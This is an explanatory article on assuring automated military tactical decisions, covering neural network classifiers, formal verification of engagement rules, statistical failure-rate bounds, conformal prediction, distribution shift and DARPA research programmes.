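# Trusted automated decision-making in military systems: combining machine learning with mathematical logic

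## Automated tactical decisions, machine learning and formal logic

A tactical decision is a choice made within seconds to hours during a military operation, such as identifying a radar contact, changing course, or engaging or holding fire. Armed forces have handed parts of such decisions to computers for about half a century. For most of that time, the computers ran rules that engineers had written by hand. Newer systems increasingly contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody has a general way to guarantee what such a component will do in a situation unlike its training data.

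Research on trusted automated decision-making tries to narrow that gap by combining formal logic with statistical learning. Formal logic can prove that a property holds in every case, while statistical learning provides components that cope with noisy sensor data and ways to measure how often those components err. The aim is assurance, meaning confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property.

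### The decision cycle and the people in it

Military writers usually describe tactical decisions with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model by the US Air Force officer John Boyd. Sensors gather data, and people and software turn the data into a picture of who is where. A person or a machine then chooses a response, and after it is carried out, new sensor data helps show whether it worked. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) splits the loop into 28 functions for naval operations that involve a weapon. Fifteen of them, including detecting, classifying and identifying a contact, come before the "decide" phase. Checking the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how military units may use force, is one of the 28 functions.

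That proportion matches where things can go wrong. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Johnson and colleagues use the case to show how time pressure and stress affect such decisions. No rule allowed the crew to fire on an airliner, but they had mistaken the aircraft for a fighter.

Designers choose a level of automation for each function and more often keep a person involved in riskier decisions. For example, a ship can track contacts automatically while only an officer may order fire. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by their autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, in the wording of the 2012 version quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, "can select and engage targets without further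 intervention by a human operator". An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous, but a person can watch and stop it. People in the field often call these arrangements human "in the loop", "out of the loop" and "on the loop", respectively.

These categories are American. International forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. The American definitions may also change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described that update as still pending in July. Recent US documents use "Department of War" for the Department of Defense, sometimes alongside the old name. The department's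 *DTM-26-001* (2026), for example, has the new name in its signature block and "DoD" in the titles of the directives it cites.

Many military systems only give advice and do not fire weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a study of such decision-support tools, Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. In its observations on the study, the ICRC warns that a learned tool can merge several analyses, each of which used to involve a person, into one recommendation that the user can only approve or reject. By some estimates in the study, the time needed to find and analyse a target could fall from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that supervision at such speeds turns into rubber-stamping, and asked Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision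 before most autonomous lethal engagements. The proposal is contestable, but the concern behind it matters for assurance, because a person who has seconds to judge a recommendation has to rely on the quality of the machine that produced it.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

Two older automated systems, the US Navy's shipboard combat system Aegis and the Army's air and missile defence system Patriot, are still in service. Both can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person approving each shot. They run if-then code, a kind of programming that a journalist quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation traces back to the days of punch cards. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace the path between them. The systems were still not safe, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but investigators could follow the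 logic afterwards.

Engineers can write a rule that a contact above a certain speed is not a ship, but they cannot list every combination of pixels that makes up a lorry under trees in the rain. A learned component does not need such a list because it compares new data with labelled examples. Project Maven, which the Department of Defense began in 2017, uses machine learning in this way to pick out objects in drone video, and people decide what to do about them. According to the ICRC, however, learned tools are harder to predict and explain, and can fail in ways that testers did not anticipate.

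### One neuron, and two kinds of error

Most learned components of this sort are neural networks, which consist of many copies of one small calculation, the neuron. Ramesh Bharadwaj, in *Breaking and Fixing Autonomous Cyber-Physical Tactical Systems*, a set of 2021 slides from the US Naval Research Laboratory, explains it with a neuron that has two inputs:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), or for short max(0, w·x + b).

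The x's are inputs, the w's are weights that set how much each input counts, and b is a constant offset. The max replaces any negative result with zero.

Suppose the neuron classifies vessels as fast boats or cargo ships. Let x₁ be speed in tens of knots and x₂ be length in hundreds of metres, with invented values w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = −0.5 and b = −0.2. An output of 0.5 or more means "fast boat".

- A 15-metre boat at 30 knots gives 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.2 = 2.125, so the answer is "fast boat".
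- A 200-metre cargo ship at 14 knots gives 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = −0.08, which the max turns into 0, so the answer is "cargo ship".
- A 100-metre fast ferry at 35 knots gives 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 2.1. The answer is "fast boat", with almost the same score as the real one.

A network arranges neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Without the max, any stack of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could only separate its classes with a straight boundary.

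A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the 0.8. The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, compares the network's outputs with the correct labels on a set of examples, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeats this many times. Training error is the share of those examples that the trained network gets wrong. A large network can bring it to zero by memorising the examples, so developers also measure test error, the share of wrong answers on a second set of examples not used in training.

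Test error is an estimate and is subject to chance. If a system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 test cases, its test error is 2 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 1 and 3 per cent. A more awkward problem is that the estimate applies only to data from the same source as the test set. If the developers collected no data on ferries, even a test error of zero gives no information about how the system performs on ferries. Engineers call such a difference between development data and data in use a distribution shift, and in war an adversary has a strong incentive to cause one.

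### Rules, specifications and proofs

Logic starts from explicit statements. Here are two rules for an air-defence display, much simplified:

- If a contact follows a civil air corridor and transmits a civil transponder code, then it is civilian.
- If a contact is civilian, then hold fire.

In automated reasoning, a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. For example, it can conclude that contact 7 is civilian because it follows a corridor and transmits a civil code, and from that derive the order to hold fire. The set of rules is called a logic program. The chain of steps from facts to conclusion is a proof, which a person can read line by line.

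A specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what a system must or must not do. One example is: for every contact c and every moment t, if c is marked civilian at t, then the system does not engage c at t. In symbols,

∀c ∀t (Civilian(c, t) → ¬Engage(c, t)).

Formal verification means proving that a model of the system meets a logically stated requirement in every case the model covers. For example, a control program might have only one line that can issue an order to engage, and that line might run only after a check, at the same moment, that the contact is not marked civilian. If the program issues an order against a contact, that line must have run, so the check passed and the contact was not marked civilian. This argument covers every contact the program could ever encounter.

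Testing cannot show that a program behaves correctly on every possible input. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a machine that tried a billion of them each second would need more than 580 years. Testers therefore sample, and samples provide little evidence about rare failures. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million at that confidence takes some three million trials without a failure. DARPA (2017), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, said that showing by trials alone that self-driving vehicles are as safe as vehicles with human operators would take millions of runs, perhaps over decades. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials but, in DARPA's judgement, gives very little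 confidence about rare events with severe consequences.

Properties of a neural network can be proved mathematically, as they can for hand-written code. The weighted sum of the neuron above rises with speed and falls with length, so among all vessels at least 150 metres long and no faster than 18 knots, the highest value belongs to one of exactly 150 metres at exactly 18 knots. That value is 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.49, just under the threshold. This single calculation proves that the neuron will never label any of the infinitely many possible vessels in that range a fast boat. The calculation becomes very much harder with millions of neurons, and for most tasks the relevant inputs cannot be written as a simple range. For example, no formula defines every image of a ship.

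Both proofs also leave open whether the symbols match the real world. In the control program, "civilian" is a label that another component sets. If a learned classifier labels an airliner as a fighter, the program can meet its specification and still fire on the airliner, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* fired on one although no rule permitted it. The link between a symbol and the sensor data that should make it true is called grounding, and later reasoning cannot repair a faulty link.

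In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, slides for a DARPA programme he manages, Benjamin Grosof (2026) describes machine learning as broadly applicable but weak in assurance, and automated reasoning as high in assurance but narrowly applicable. He adds that automated reasoning tends to take longer, sometimes exponentially longer, when the rules are written in a richer language. Whether a combination would have the strengths of both or the weaknesses of both is an open engineering question, and most of the research tries to answer it.

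### Where the agenda comes from

In February 2018 the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Department of Defense independent advice, published *Design and Acquisition of Software for Defense Systems*. The report is mostly about how the department buys and updates ordinary software, but the last of its seven recommendations concerns machine learning. It calls for DARPA, the department's laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, to set up research programmes on machine learning in defence systems. These would focus mainly on efficient testing, independent verification and validation (checks by people other than the developers) and resistance to cyberattack. The recommendation also calls for a shared store of data and a published method for building, validating and deploying such systems.

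In section 868 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress required the department to implement the recommendations within 18 months, according to *Implementing Continuous Iterative Development and Acquisition* (2019) by the NDIA, a defence industry association. The recommendation on machine learning was for better testing and independent checks, and did not mention mathematical logic. Researchers made the case for proofs.

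One group at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, in a centre for high-assurance computing, made this case. Bharadwaj, whose background is in radar, electronic warfare and software engineering, gives the group's objective as "Machine Learning for High Assurance" and names mathematical logic and statistical learning as its underlying theories. In his slides, he quotes the Defense Science Board's recommendation as a reason for the work. The group's definition of a dependable system draws on both theories, with logical arguments to establish safety and statistics to establish reliability, while trust remains a research question.

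To discuss that last part, Bharadwaj and Ilya Parker of the company 3D Rationality organised an online workshop on Trusted Automated Decision-Making in March 2021. It ran alongside ETAPS, a group of European conferences on software theory. The call for papers, *TADM 2021* (2021), opens with two questions: when people can trust an automated decision, and whether it is enough that the decision be explainable, secure and fair. Its suggested test problems came from finance, criminal justice and robotics rather than from weapons, which suggests that the organisers considered the problem a general one. *TADM-2023 Call for Papers and Presentations* (Bharadwaj, 2023) widened the agenda for the second workshop, in Paris in April 2023, to include large language models and whether formal methods could find and fix flaws in the code they generate.

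DARPA had started on a parallel track before the 2018 recommendation, citing an earlier Defense Science Board study of autonomy from 2016. Three of its programmes mark the stages since:

- In August 2017 it announced Assured Autonomy, which, as DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes it, develops safety evidence for vehicles with learned components at the design stage and keeps checking that evidence while they operate.
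- In June 2022 DARPA (2022) sought proposals for ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), which moves the logic inside the learning system by building algorithms that combine symbolic reasoning with training on data.
- In February 2026 it opened CLARA, which, according to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), is to compose many learned and logical components into larger systems with proofs that people can follow, and for which DARPA (2026) later set an expected start date of 22 June.

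## Safety, reliability and trust: what can be proved and what can only be measured

The Naval Research Laboratory group relies on logical argument for safety and on statistics for reliability, and treats trust as an open research question. Bharadwaj defines the three terms in his slides roughly as follows:

- Safety: the system has no "unintended engagements" with other agents around it, under any circumstances.
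- Reliability: the system operates robustly under all fielded conditions, including distribution shifts that arise naturally or that an adversary causes.
- Trust: the system's actions are interpretable, secure and fair. The slides nonetheless mark trust, like safety, as something to prove by logical argument.

The phrase "unintended engagements" comes from the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09. As quoted in the slides, the directive calls for guidelines that minimise the consequences of failures leading to such engagements. Bharadwaj's definition is stricter because it allows no unintended engagements, and only a proof can establish that none will ever occur.

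### Hard cases for the definition

A system that never fires can trivially be proved to meet the safety definition, because a program with no instruction to engage cannot engage anything by mistake. Computer scientists therefore distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens), and a useful specification needs both. In the naval scheme, usefulness falls under reliability. If a ship's system holds fire against an incoming missile and the ship is lost, the loss counts as a reliability failure, not a safety failure, because no unintended engagement occurred. An engineer who ranked safety above reliability because of their names would tune the system to hold fire in every doubtful case, which is sensible near a civil air corridor but could be fatal under attack.

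High accuracy can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose one contact in 10,000 is an airliner with a broken transponder. A classifier that labels every such airliner hostile and everything else correctly is right 99.99 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj makes a related point under the heading that "good enough" decisions are not accurate, and notes that labels for subclasses of the data are often unavailable. Without a label for airliners with broken transponders, testers cannot work out the error rate for them. Even with labels, a random test set of 30,000 contacts would contain only about three of these airliners. A classifier that got all three right could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be wrong on up to 63 per cent of such airliners.

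A harder problem for the split is that safety can depend on reliability, because a proof about contacts marked civilian relies on the classifier that marks them. If the classifier misses one civilian aircraft in 1,000, the proof protects only the other 999. In symbols,

P(engage a civilian) ≤ P(a civilian contact lacks the mark).

The number on the right can only come from statistics. Proof and measurement are easiest to separate when a requirement mentions nothing that a learned component has to recognise, such as "the vessel stays inside its assigned area" or "no order to engage goes out without an officer's command". The requirement people care about most, "no attack on civilians", is not of this kind, because a learned component has to recognise who is a civilian.

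### Five levels of criticality

Bharadwaj also ranks learned systems by what is at stake.

| Level | Name | Examples from the slides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-critical | Film recommendations, tagging faces in photographs, identifying birds |
| 1 | Pecuniary | Credit-card fraud alerts, automated trading, creditworthiness checks, COVID health passes |
| 2 | Lifestyle | Predicting reoffending, biometric identification of suspects, automated radiology |
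| 3 | Safety-critical | Autonomous vehicles, firefighting, disposal of explosive or radioactive ordnance |
| 4 | Mission-critical | Control of nuclear reactors and power grids, automated warfighting systems, nuclear missiles |

The slides distinguish virtual systems, which have no physical interaction with their surroundings, from cyber-physical ones, which put human safety at risk. Bharadwaj calls the transfer of commercial technology from the virtual world to the physical one the "most insidious issue". A film service, for example, can tolerate one wrong recommendation in ten and learn from each mistake, so its engineers have had little reason to measure rare errors, let alone prove anything about them.

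The ranking depends more on the field of use than on the harm. Automated radiology is classed as "lifestyle", although a missed tumour can kill. A military decision aid that only displays a recommendation is virtual by this definition, even if an officer has seconds to act on it and the result is a missile launch. The levels also lack target failure rates, so an engineer cannot work out how much evidence each level requires. Civil aviation sets such a rate for its most serious category, where a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

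### Trusted and trustworthy

In the ordinary sense, a crew trusts a decision aid if it acts on the aid's recommendations without checking each one. The aid is trustworthy if that reliance is justified. A crew can trust a poor aid because it performed well in easy exercises, or ignore a good one because of a single memorable false alarm. In computer security, by contrast, a component is called "trusted" if its failure would break the system's protection, whether or not anybody has grounds for relying on it.

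Bharadwaj's slides list "trust", while SAI Conference's speaker profile, *Ramesh Bharadwaj*, gives the aims of his research as safety, reliability and trustworthiness. "Trustworthiness" fits his definition better, since "interpretable", "secure" and "fair" all describe the system. But none of these qualities makes a decision correct. For example, the rule that every contact with a civil transponder code is civilian is interpretable, but a hostile pilot can defeat it by transmitting such a code. Fairness is harder to define in a tactical setting. It could mean that a classifier should not mistake one region's fishing boats for attack craft more often than another's, but the slides don't specify a measure.

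Military testers put more weight on users' attitudes. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a roadmap for testing military AI, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) want the acquisition community to assess whether service members will have "appropriately calibrated trust". Trust is calibrated when reliance rises and falls with the quality of the advice. Suppose that in an exercise a crew accepts 95 per cent of the correct recommendations and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Their trust is high but poorly calibrated. A crew that accepted 90 per cent of the correct recommendations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones would be far safer with the same machine.

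Trust is hardest to calibrate when a crew has little time to judge the machine, which is also when it may rely on the machine most. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School study, argues that the level of automation should adapt to the situation, with more engagement decisions automated when time is very short. The National Academies held a workshop in September 2022 on "justified confidence" in AI for the US Army, whose tactical leaders often work with poor connectivity and incomplete information. In those conditions, confidence has to be justified before the operation starts.

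### The argument for combining learning with logic

What sort of justification would be enough? The case for pairing statistical learning with formal logic has four premises:

1. Grave decisions need guarantees that extend to cases nobody has tested.
2. Learning gives guarantees only for data like those in the tests.
3. Logic covers every case, within its assumptions.
4. Hand-written rules alone cannot cope with the variety of the field.

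Therefore, anyone who wants to automate grave decisions has to combine the two.

The demand for guarantees is a value judgement, and people do not apply it to each other. Navies give officers command after a finite number of exercises and examinations, without proof of how they will act in a new situation. One reply is that officers err separately, whereas 50 ships running the same classifier all share its mistakes. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), writing from the British defence laboratory Dstl, applies a more modest standard by asking whether risks are "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". By that standard, a measured failure rate is useful even without a guarantee. Porter and colleagues point out that many such systems are already in the field, so testers "cannot wait for perfect solutions".

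The claim about logic is true almost by definition, but its practical value depends on whether the assumptions hold. In a 2019 crash that Bharadwaj describes, the remote pilot of a 95-kilogram drone lost control and activated the "kill switch", which had no effect. A proof that assumed the switch worked would have been valid but useless. The claim about hand-written rules is strongest for image recognition. Aegis and Patriot show that such rules can run an air defence from radar tracks, though imperfectly.

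Even if all four premises hold, the argument supports combining machine learning with logic only as the best prospect for people who have already decided to automate tasks that involve recognition. A commander can also decline to automate the decision, or allow automation only in a narrow setting such as an empty stretch of ocean. And a combined system keeps the weaknesses of its learned part wherever the logic depends on a learned label.

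The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that statistical methods cannot give strong guarantees for what a learned system will do in new conditions. If they could, the logic would be useful but not essential.

### What a clean test record proves

Consider the most favourable case, a system that passes every test. Let p be its true failure rate, and suppose that the trials are independent and drawn from the same conditions as real use. The chance of passing all n trials is

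(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the largest p that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the failure rate were any higher than that, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 per cent. The previous section's 3/n bound comes from this reasoning. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 clean trials, a hundredth of the number needed for 10⁻⁶. Medicine uses the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of the n patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the drug may still cause it in up to 3/n of patients.

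The 3/n bound assumes no failures, an unchanged system and independent trials. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ then takes about 4.7 million trials. If the developers retrain the network to remove the fault, every weight may change, and strictly the count starts again from zero. Independence is also easy to overstate. Video frames from the same flight share weather, terrain and camera, so 30,000 frames from 30 flights amount in the worst case to 30 trials. The bound is then about 10 per cent, rather than the 0.01 per cent obtained by counting each frame as a trial.

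Airliners require fewer than one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper about conventional programs, concludes that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability this high. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, also require excessive testing.

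Redundancy can reduce the testing needed if the redundant programs can be assumed to fail independently. In that case, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption behind such designs. Checking it directly means looking for joint failures, which takes about as many trials as testing the pair from scratch. The assumption is particularly doubtful for learned components. For example, two networks trained on the same ship images, none of which show ferries, are likely to misidentify the same ferries.

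Ashmore, however, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the NASA result, because running 3,000 trials to show a failure rate of one in 1,000 is practical for many systems. Testing becomes difficult when the tolerable failure rate is very low.

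### Searching for rare failures

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (Litton, Drusinsky and Michael, 2024) notes that mature autonomous vehicles fail so rarely that testing alone is unlikely to reveal the critical cases. The paper adapts the cross-entropy method, a search that runs in a simulator. The computer generates a batch of random scenarios, scores each by how closely it meets the goal of the search, and keeps a small "elite" of the best. It then shifts the probabilities so that the next batch resembles the elite, and repeats the process to map the boundary between correct and incorrect behaviour.

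A related technique, importance sampling, uses such a search to estimate a failure rate. Let f be the probability of each scenario in real use and g its probability in the modified search. After N runs, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of f/g over the runs that failed.

Suppose that failures have a probability of one in a million in real use, and that the search raises it evenly to one in ten. A thousand runs then produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/100,000, which gives an estimate of one in a million. Ordinary trials would need millions of runs. This reduction depends on a simulator that reproduces the failures and on knowledge of f, the frequency of each situation in the field, which in war is strongly influenced by the enemy.

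Litton and colleagues also make the distinction between proof and measurement less clear. They train a model on simulated runs to assess whether the vehicle is behaving correctly, and propose such "machine-learned correctness properties" as an alternative to requirements written in logic. Developers can build them without doctoral-level expertise in formal methods, and the models can cover any behaviour the simulator produces. However, the learned model that checks the vehicle has an error rate of its own.

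### Conformal prediction

The bound of 3/n describes a system as a whole. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, attaches a guarantee to the system's answers. Instead of one label, the system gives a set of labels, with a promise about how often the set contains the right one. The common version works in four steps:

1. Set aside n examples with known labels that played no part in training. These are the calibration examples.
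2. For each one, compute how badly the network did, for instance 1 minus the score it gave to the correct label. Call the result s.
3. Choose a tolerable miss rate α. Sort the values of s from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, report every label whose value of s would be at most q.

With 999 calibration contacts and an α of 5 per cent, k is 950. If the 950th value is 0.8, the system reports every label with a network score of at least 0.2. A contact with scores of 0.55 for "fast boat", 0.40 for "ferry" and 0.05 for "cargo ship" gets the set {fast boat, ferry}, and the system can pass the contact to a person. A contact with a score of 0.97 for "cargo ship" gets the set {cargo ship}.

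The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however badly the network is trained. The proof relies on ranking the new contact's value of s, for its true label, with the 999 values from calibration. If all 1,000 contacts come from the same source in no particular order, the new value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set includes the true label.

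The whole proof depends on the examples coming "in no particular order". Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that rearranging the examples does not change the probability of seeing them. Cards from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable, and so are independent contacts from one unchanging source.

The shortage of data also limits conformal prediction. For a miss rate of 10⁻⁶, step 3 needs at least 999,999 calibration examples. With fewer, position k lies beyond the end of the list, and the only valid answer is the set of all labels. That set always contains the correct label but, like the system that never fires, is of no use.

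The guarantee is also an average over all contacts. With 99 per cent coverage, 10,000 contacts produce about 100 misses, and the guarantee does not ensure that they are spread evenly. If the system gives 500 contacts the single label "hostile", all 100 misses could be among them, making one in five of those labels wrong. Engineers can calibrate separately for each class of contact, which gives a guarantee for airliners, for example, as well as for contacts overall. But this requires enough labelled examples of each class, and Bharadwaj's point about missing subclass labels applies again.

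### Distribution shift and an adapting enemy

How much does a guarantee lose when conditions change? Let d be the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's probability in testing and its probability in use. Statisticians call d the total variation distance. No event can then gain more than d in probability, and "the system fails" is an event. A clean record of n trials therefore supports only

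failure rate in use < 3/n + d,

and the coverage of conformal prediction can drop from 1 − α to 1 − α − d. Suppose a system has passed 3 million trials, and 1 per cent of the contacts in a new theatre are of a type that was absent from the tests. The bound rises from 0.0001 per cent to 1.0001 per cent, ten thousand times as high. For very rare failures, the similarity between testing and use matters far more than the number of tests.

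Engineers can correct for some shifts by reweighting the calibration data. If cargo ships made up 90 per cent of the calibration contacts but make up 50 per cent in the new theatre, engineers can give each cargo ship less weight and every other vessel more, in proportion to the change. With the right weights, coverage returns to its guaranteed level. The method fails for a type of vessel that never appeared in calibration, because there are no examples to reweight. It also fails when the same inputs come to have different correct labels, as when hostile aircraft start to transmit civil codes. Only new labelled examples can reveal this kind of change.

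Another option is to allow for new kinds of contact when calibrating. An engineer who assumes that at most 3 per cent of contacts will be of entirely new kinds can calibrate for 98 per cent coverage and still promise 95 per cent overall. But someone has to justify the 3 per cent figure, and the approach is of little use when the tolerable failure rate is one in a million.

A third approach drops the assumption about the source altogether and corrects the system as it goes. After each answer, the system learns whether its set contained the true label. It then adjusts the working miss rate a:

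new a = old a + γ(α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 for a wrong set and 0 for a correct one, and γ is a small step size. Each miss makes the following sets larger, and each success makes them slightly smaller. The long-run share of misses approaches α for any sequence of data, even one that an enemy has chosen. With a step size of 0.01 and a starting rate of 5 per cent, the average lies within about one percentage point of the target after 10,000 answers. That is a remarkable result, but its conditions fit tactical decisions badly. The system needs prompt and truthful feedback, while a crew may never learn what a distant contact really was. And an enemy can leave the average intact while concentrating the misses in the ten minutes of an attack.

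An adapting enemy undermines the idea of a failure rate, which assumes that situations arise by chance. A fault that random traffic would trigger once in a million contacts is harmless in peacetime, but an opponent who discovers it can trigger it every time, for instance by slightly altering a sensor's input. A defender can look for such faults in simulation using the search method of Litton and colleagues, but an opponent with a good copy of the system could run the same search.

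Porter and colleagues therefore advise testers to estimate how quickly adversaries can develop ways to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can respond. Testers then compare these two speeds instead of applying a fixed pass mark. If an opponent needs three months to find a weakness and a full retest takes six, the test evidence is always out of date. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit body that runs research centres for the US government, also notes that a fielded system may modify its own logic as it learns.

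Besides using statistics and logic, people can reason about untested cases by understanding how a system works. Engineers trust a bridge under loads nobody has tried because they understand what holds it up. Porter and colleagues want a similar understanding of autonomous systems, based on a validated model of what causes their decisions, and argue that testers cannot draw inferences about untested scenarios when the system is a black box. The premise about learning is therefore too strong as it stands. Statistical guarantees can extend beyond the test data given a defensible assumption about how the new data differ. Like logical proofs, they then hold as long as their assumptions do. The remaining difference is that the statistical assumptions concern the whole mix of situations in the field, which an enemy can change at will, whereas a well-chosen logical requirement may depend only on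 a few facts about the system itself.

### Work on guarantees under shift in 2025 and 2026

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) programme aims to predict how AI systems perform beyond their tests. Its 2024 call for proposals states that methods for guaranteeing the capabilities and limits of AI systems "do not currently exist". The programme is to find out whether mathematics combined with better measurement can supply them. AIQ concerns generative AI, such as language models, rather than radar classifiers, but the same obstacle applies to both. According to the programme's web page, current evaluations resemble quizzes for people, and there is no reason to expect the same answers after a simple rewording of the questions.

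The call divides the work into three levels: predicting performance on a specific problem, predicting it across a class of problems, and predicting which model design suits a class. For specific problems, the target is a prediction within 5 per cent of the measured value. The work has two 18-month phases, with a planned start in January 2025.

That target is modest for grave decisions. If the value is an accuracy, a prediction of 99.99 per cent would pass even if the measured accuracy were 95.3 per cent, which would make failures 470 times as common as predicted. One suggested check is leave-k-out cross-validation, in which evaluators hide some examples and try to predict the results on them. Examples hidden at random are exchangeable with the rest, so success on that check would reveal little about distribution shift. The work on whole classes of problems is more relevant, because it requires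 predictions about regions that the test points only sample.

Some teams develop the mathematics and others try to refute it by experiment. According to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the software company has a $3.7 million contract to do this experimental testing. It plans to generate difficult problems from outside a model's usual domain, which would test for shift directly. *MAGNET*, a paper for a December 2025 workshop, describes Kitware's tool. A theorist enters a claim about a model's performance on an "evaluation card", and the tool runs reproducible experiments to verify or falsify it. The paper presents an early vision and a prototype, so it contributes to method but does not yet show that any guarantee holds.

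In July 2026, a workshop in Seoul with several organisers from the programme accepted more than 100 papers on theory and testing. ICML's description of the workshop, *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, still includes the research question of when performance will extrapolate "under scale, shift, or composition". Patrick Shafto, the programme's manager, gave a keynote there on progress after one year. In his abstract, also in *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, he wrote that current evaluation has "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

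Neither that abstract nor the account of the workshop in Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports how close any team has come to the 5 per cent target. The keynote covered recent work that uses AI to translate the programme's theories into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Such a check can confirm that a bound follows from its assumptions. If the bound assumes exchangeability, someone still has to find out whether next month's contacts will resemble last month's.

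## Writing rules of engagement and safety requirements in logic

A machine-checked proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. For a tactical system, that statement usually starts as a sentence in an order, a safety standard or a treaty, which someone has to translate into symbols. These sentences mostly concern time (hold fire until ordered), duty (attacks on civilians are forbidden) or exceptions (unless the contact attacks), and logicians have developed a family of formal languages for each.

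### Time, duty and exceptions

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary statements. G p means that p holds at every moment from now on, F p that p holds now or at some later moment, and p U q that p holds until q does. Some versions add time limits, so that F≤10 p means "p within ten seconds". Here are three requirements in this notation:

- Never engage a contact marked civilian: G(civilian → ¬engage).
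- Hold fire until an officer gives the order: ¬engage U order.
- After an abort command, stop within ten seconds: G(abort → F≤10 stopped).

To check such a formula, engineers describe the system as a set of states with possible steps between them, and mark which basic statements are true in each state. A program called a model checker then searches for a path that breaks the formula. If there is none, the formula is proved for that model. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that reasoning in temporal logic is very hard in the worst case, which means that long formulas can make the search impractically slow.

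The "until" formula can misstate the rule in two ways. First, the standard definition of p U q also requires q to happen eventually, so a patrol on which the officer never orders fire would violate the rule. A variant called "weak until" removes that requirement. Second, neither version restricts anything after the order, so one order against one contact would permit fire for the rest of the mission. To require a separate order for each engagement, an engineer has to write G(engage(c) → ordered(c)) for every contact c.

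Deontic logic, which *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) traces to the philosopher von Wright, deals with duties. O p means that p is obligatory, O¬p that p is forbidden, and P p, defined as ¬O¬p, that p is permitted. A rule protecting hospitals might read

hospital(x) → O¬attack(x).

This can be true even if somebody attacks a hospital, because a breach of duty does not contradict the duty. A system can therefore reason about what follows a breach, such as a duty to report it. However, the textbook definition of permission allows anything the rules do not forbid, including acts they fail to mention, whereas a commander may intend that units use force only with explicit authority.

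Defeasible rules hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. The earlier rule about civil transponder codes could become:

- r₁: civil code(c) ⇒ civilian(c)
- r₂: civil code(c) ∧ attack run(c) ⇒ ¬civilian(c)
- r₂ > r₁

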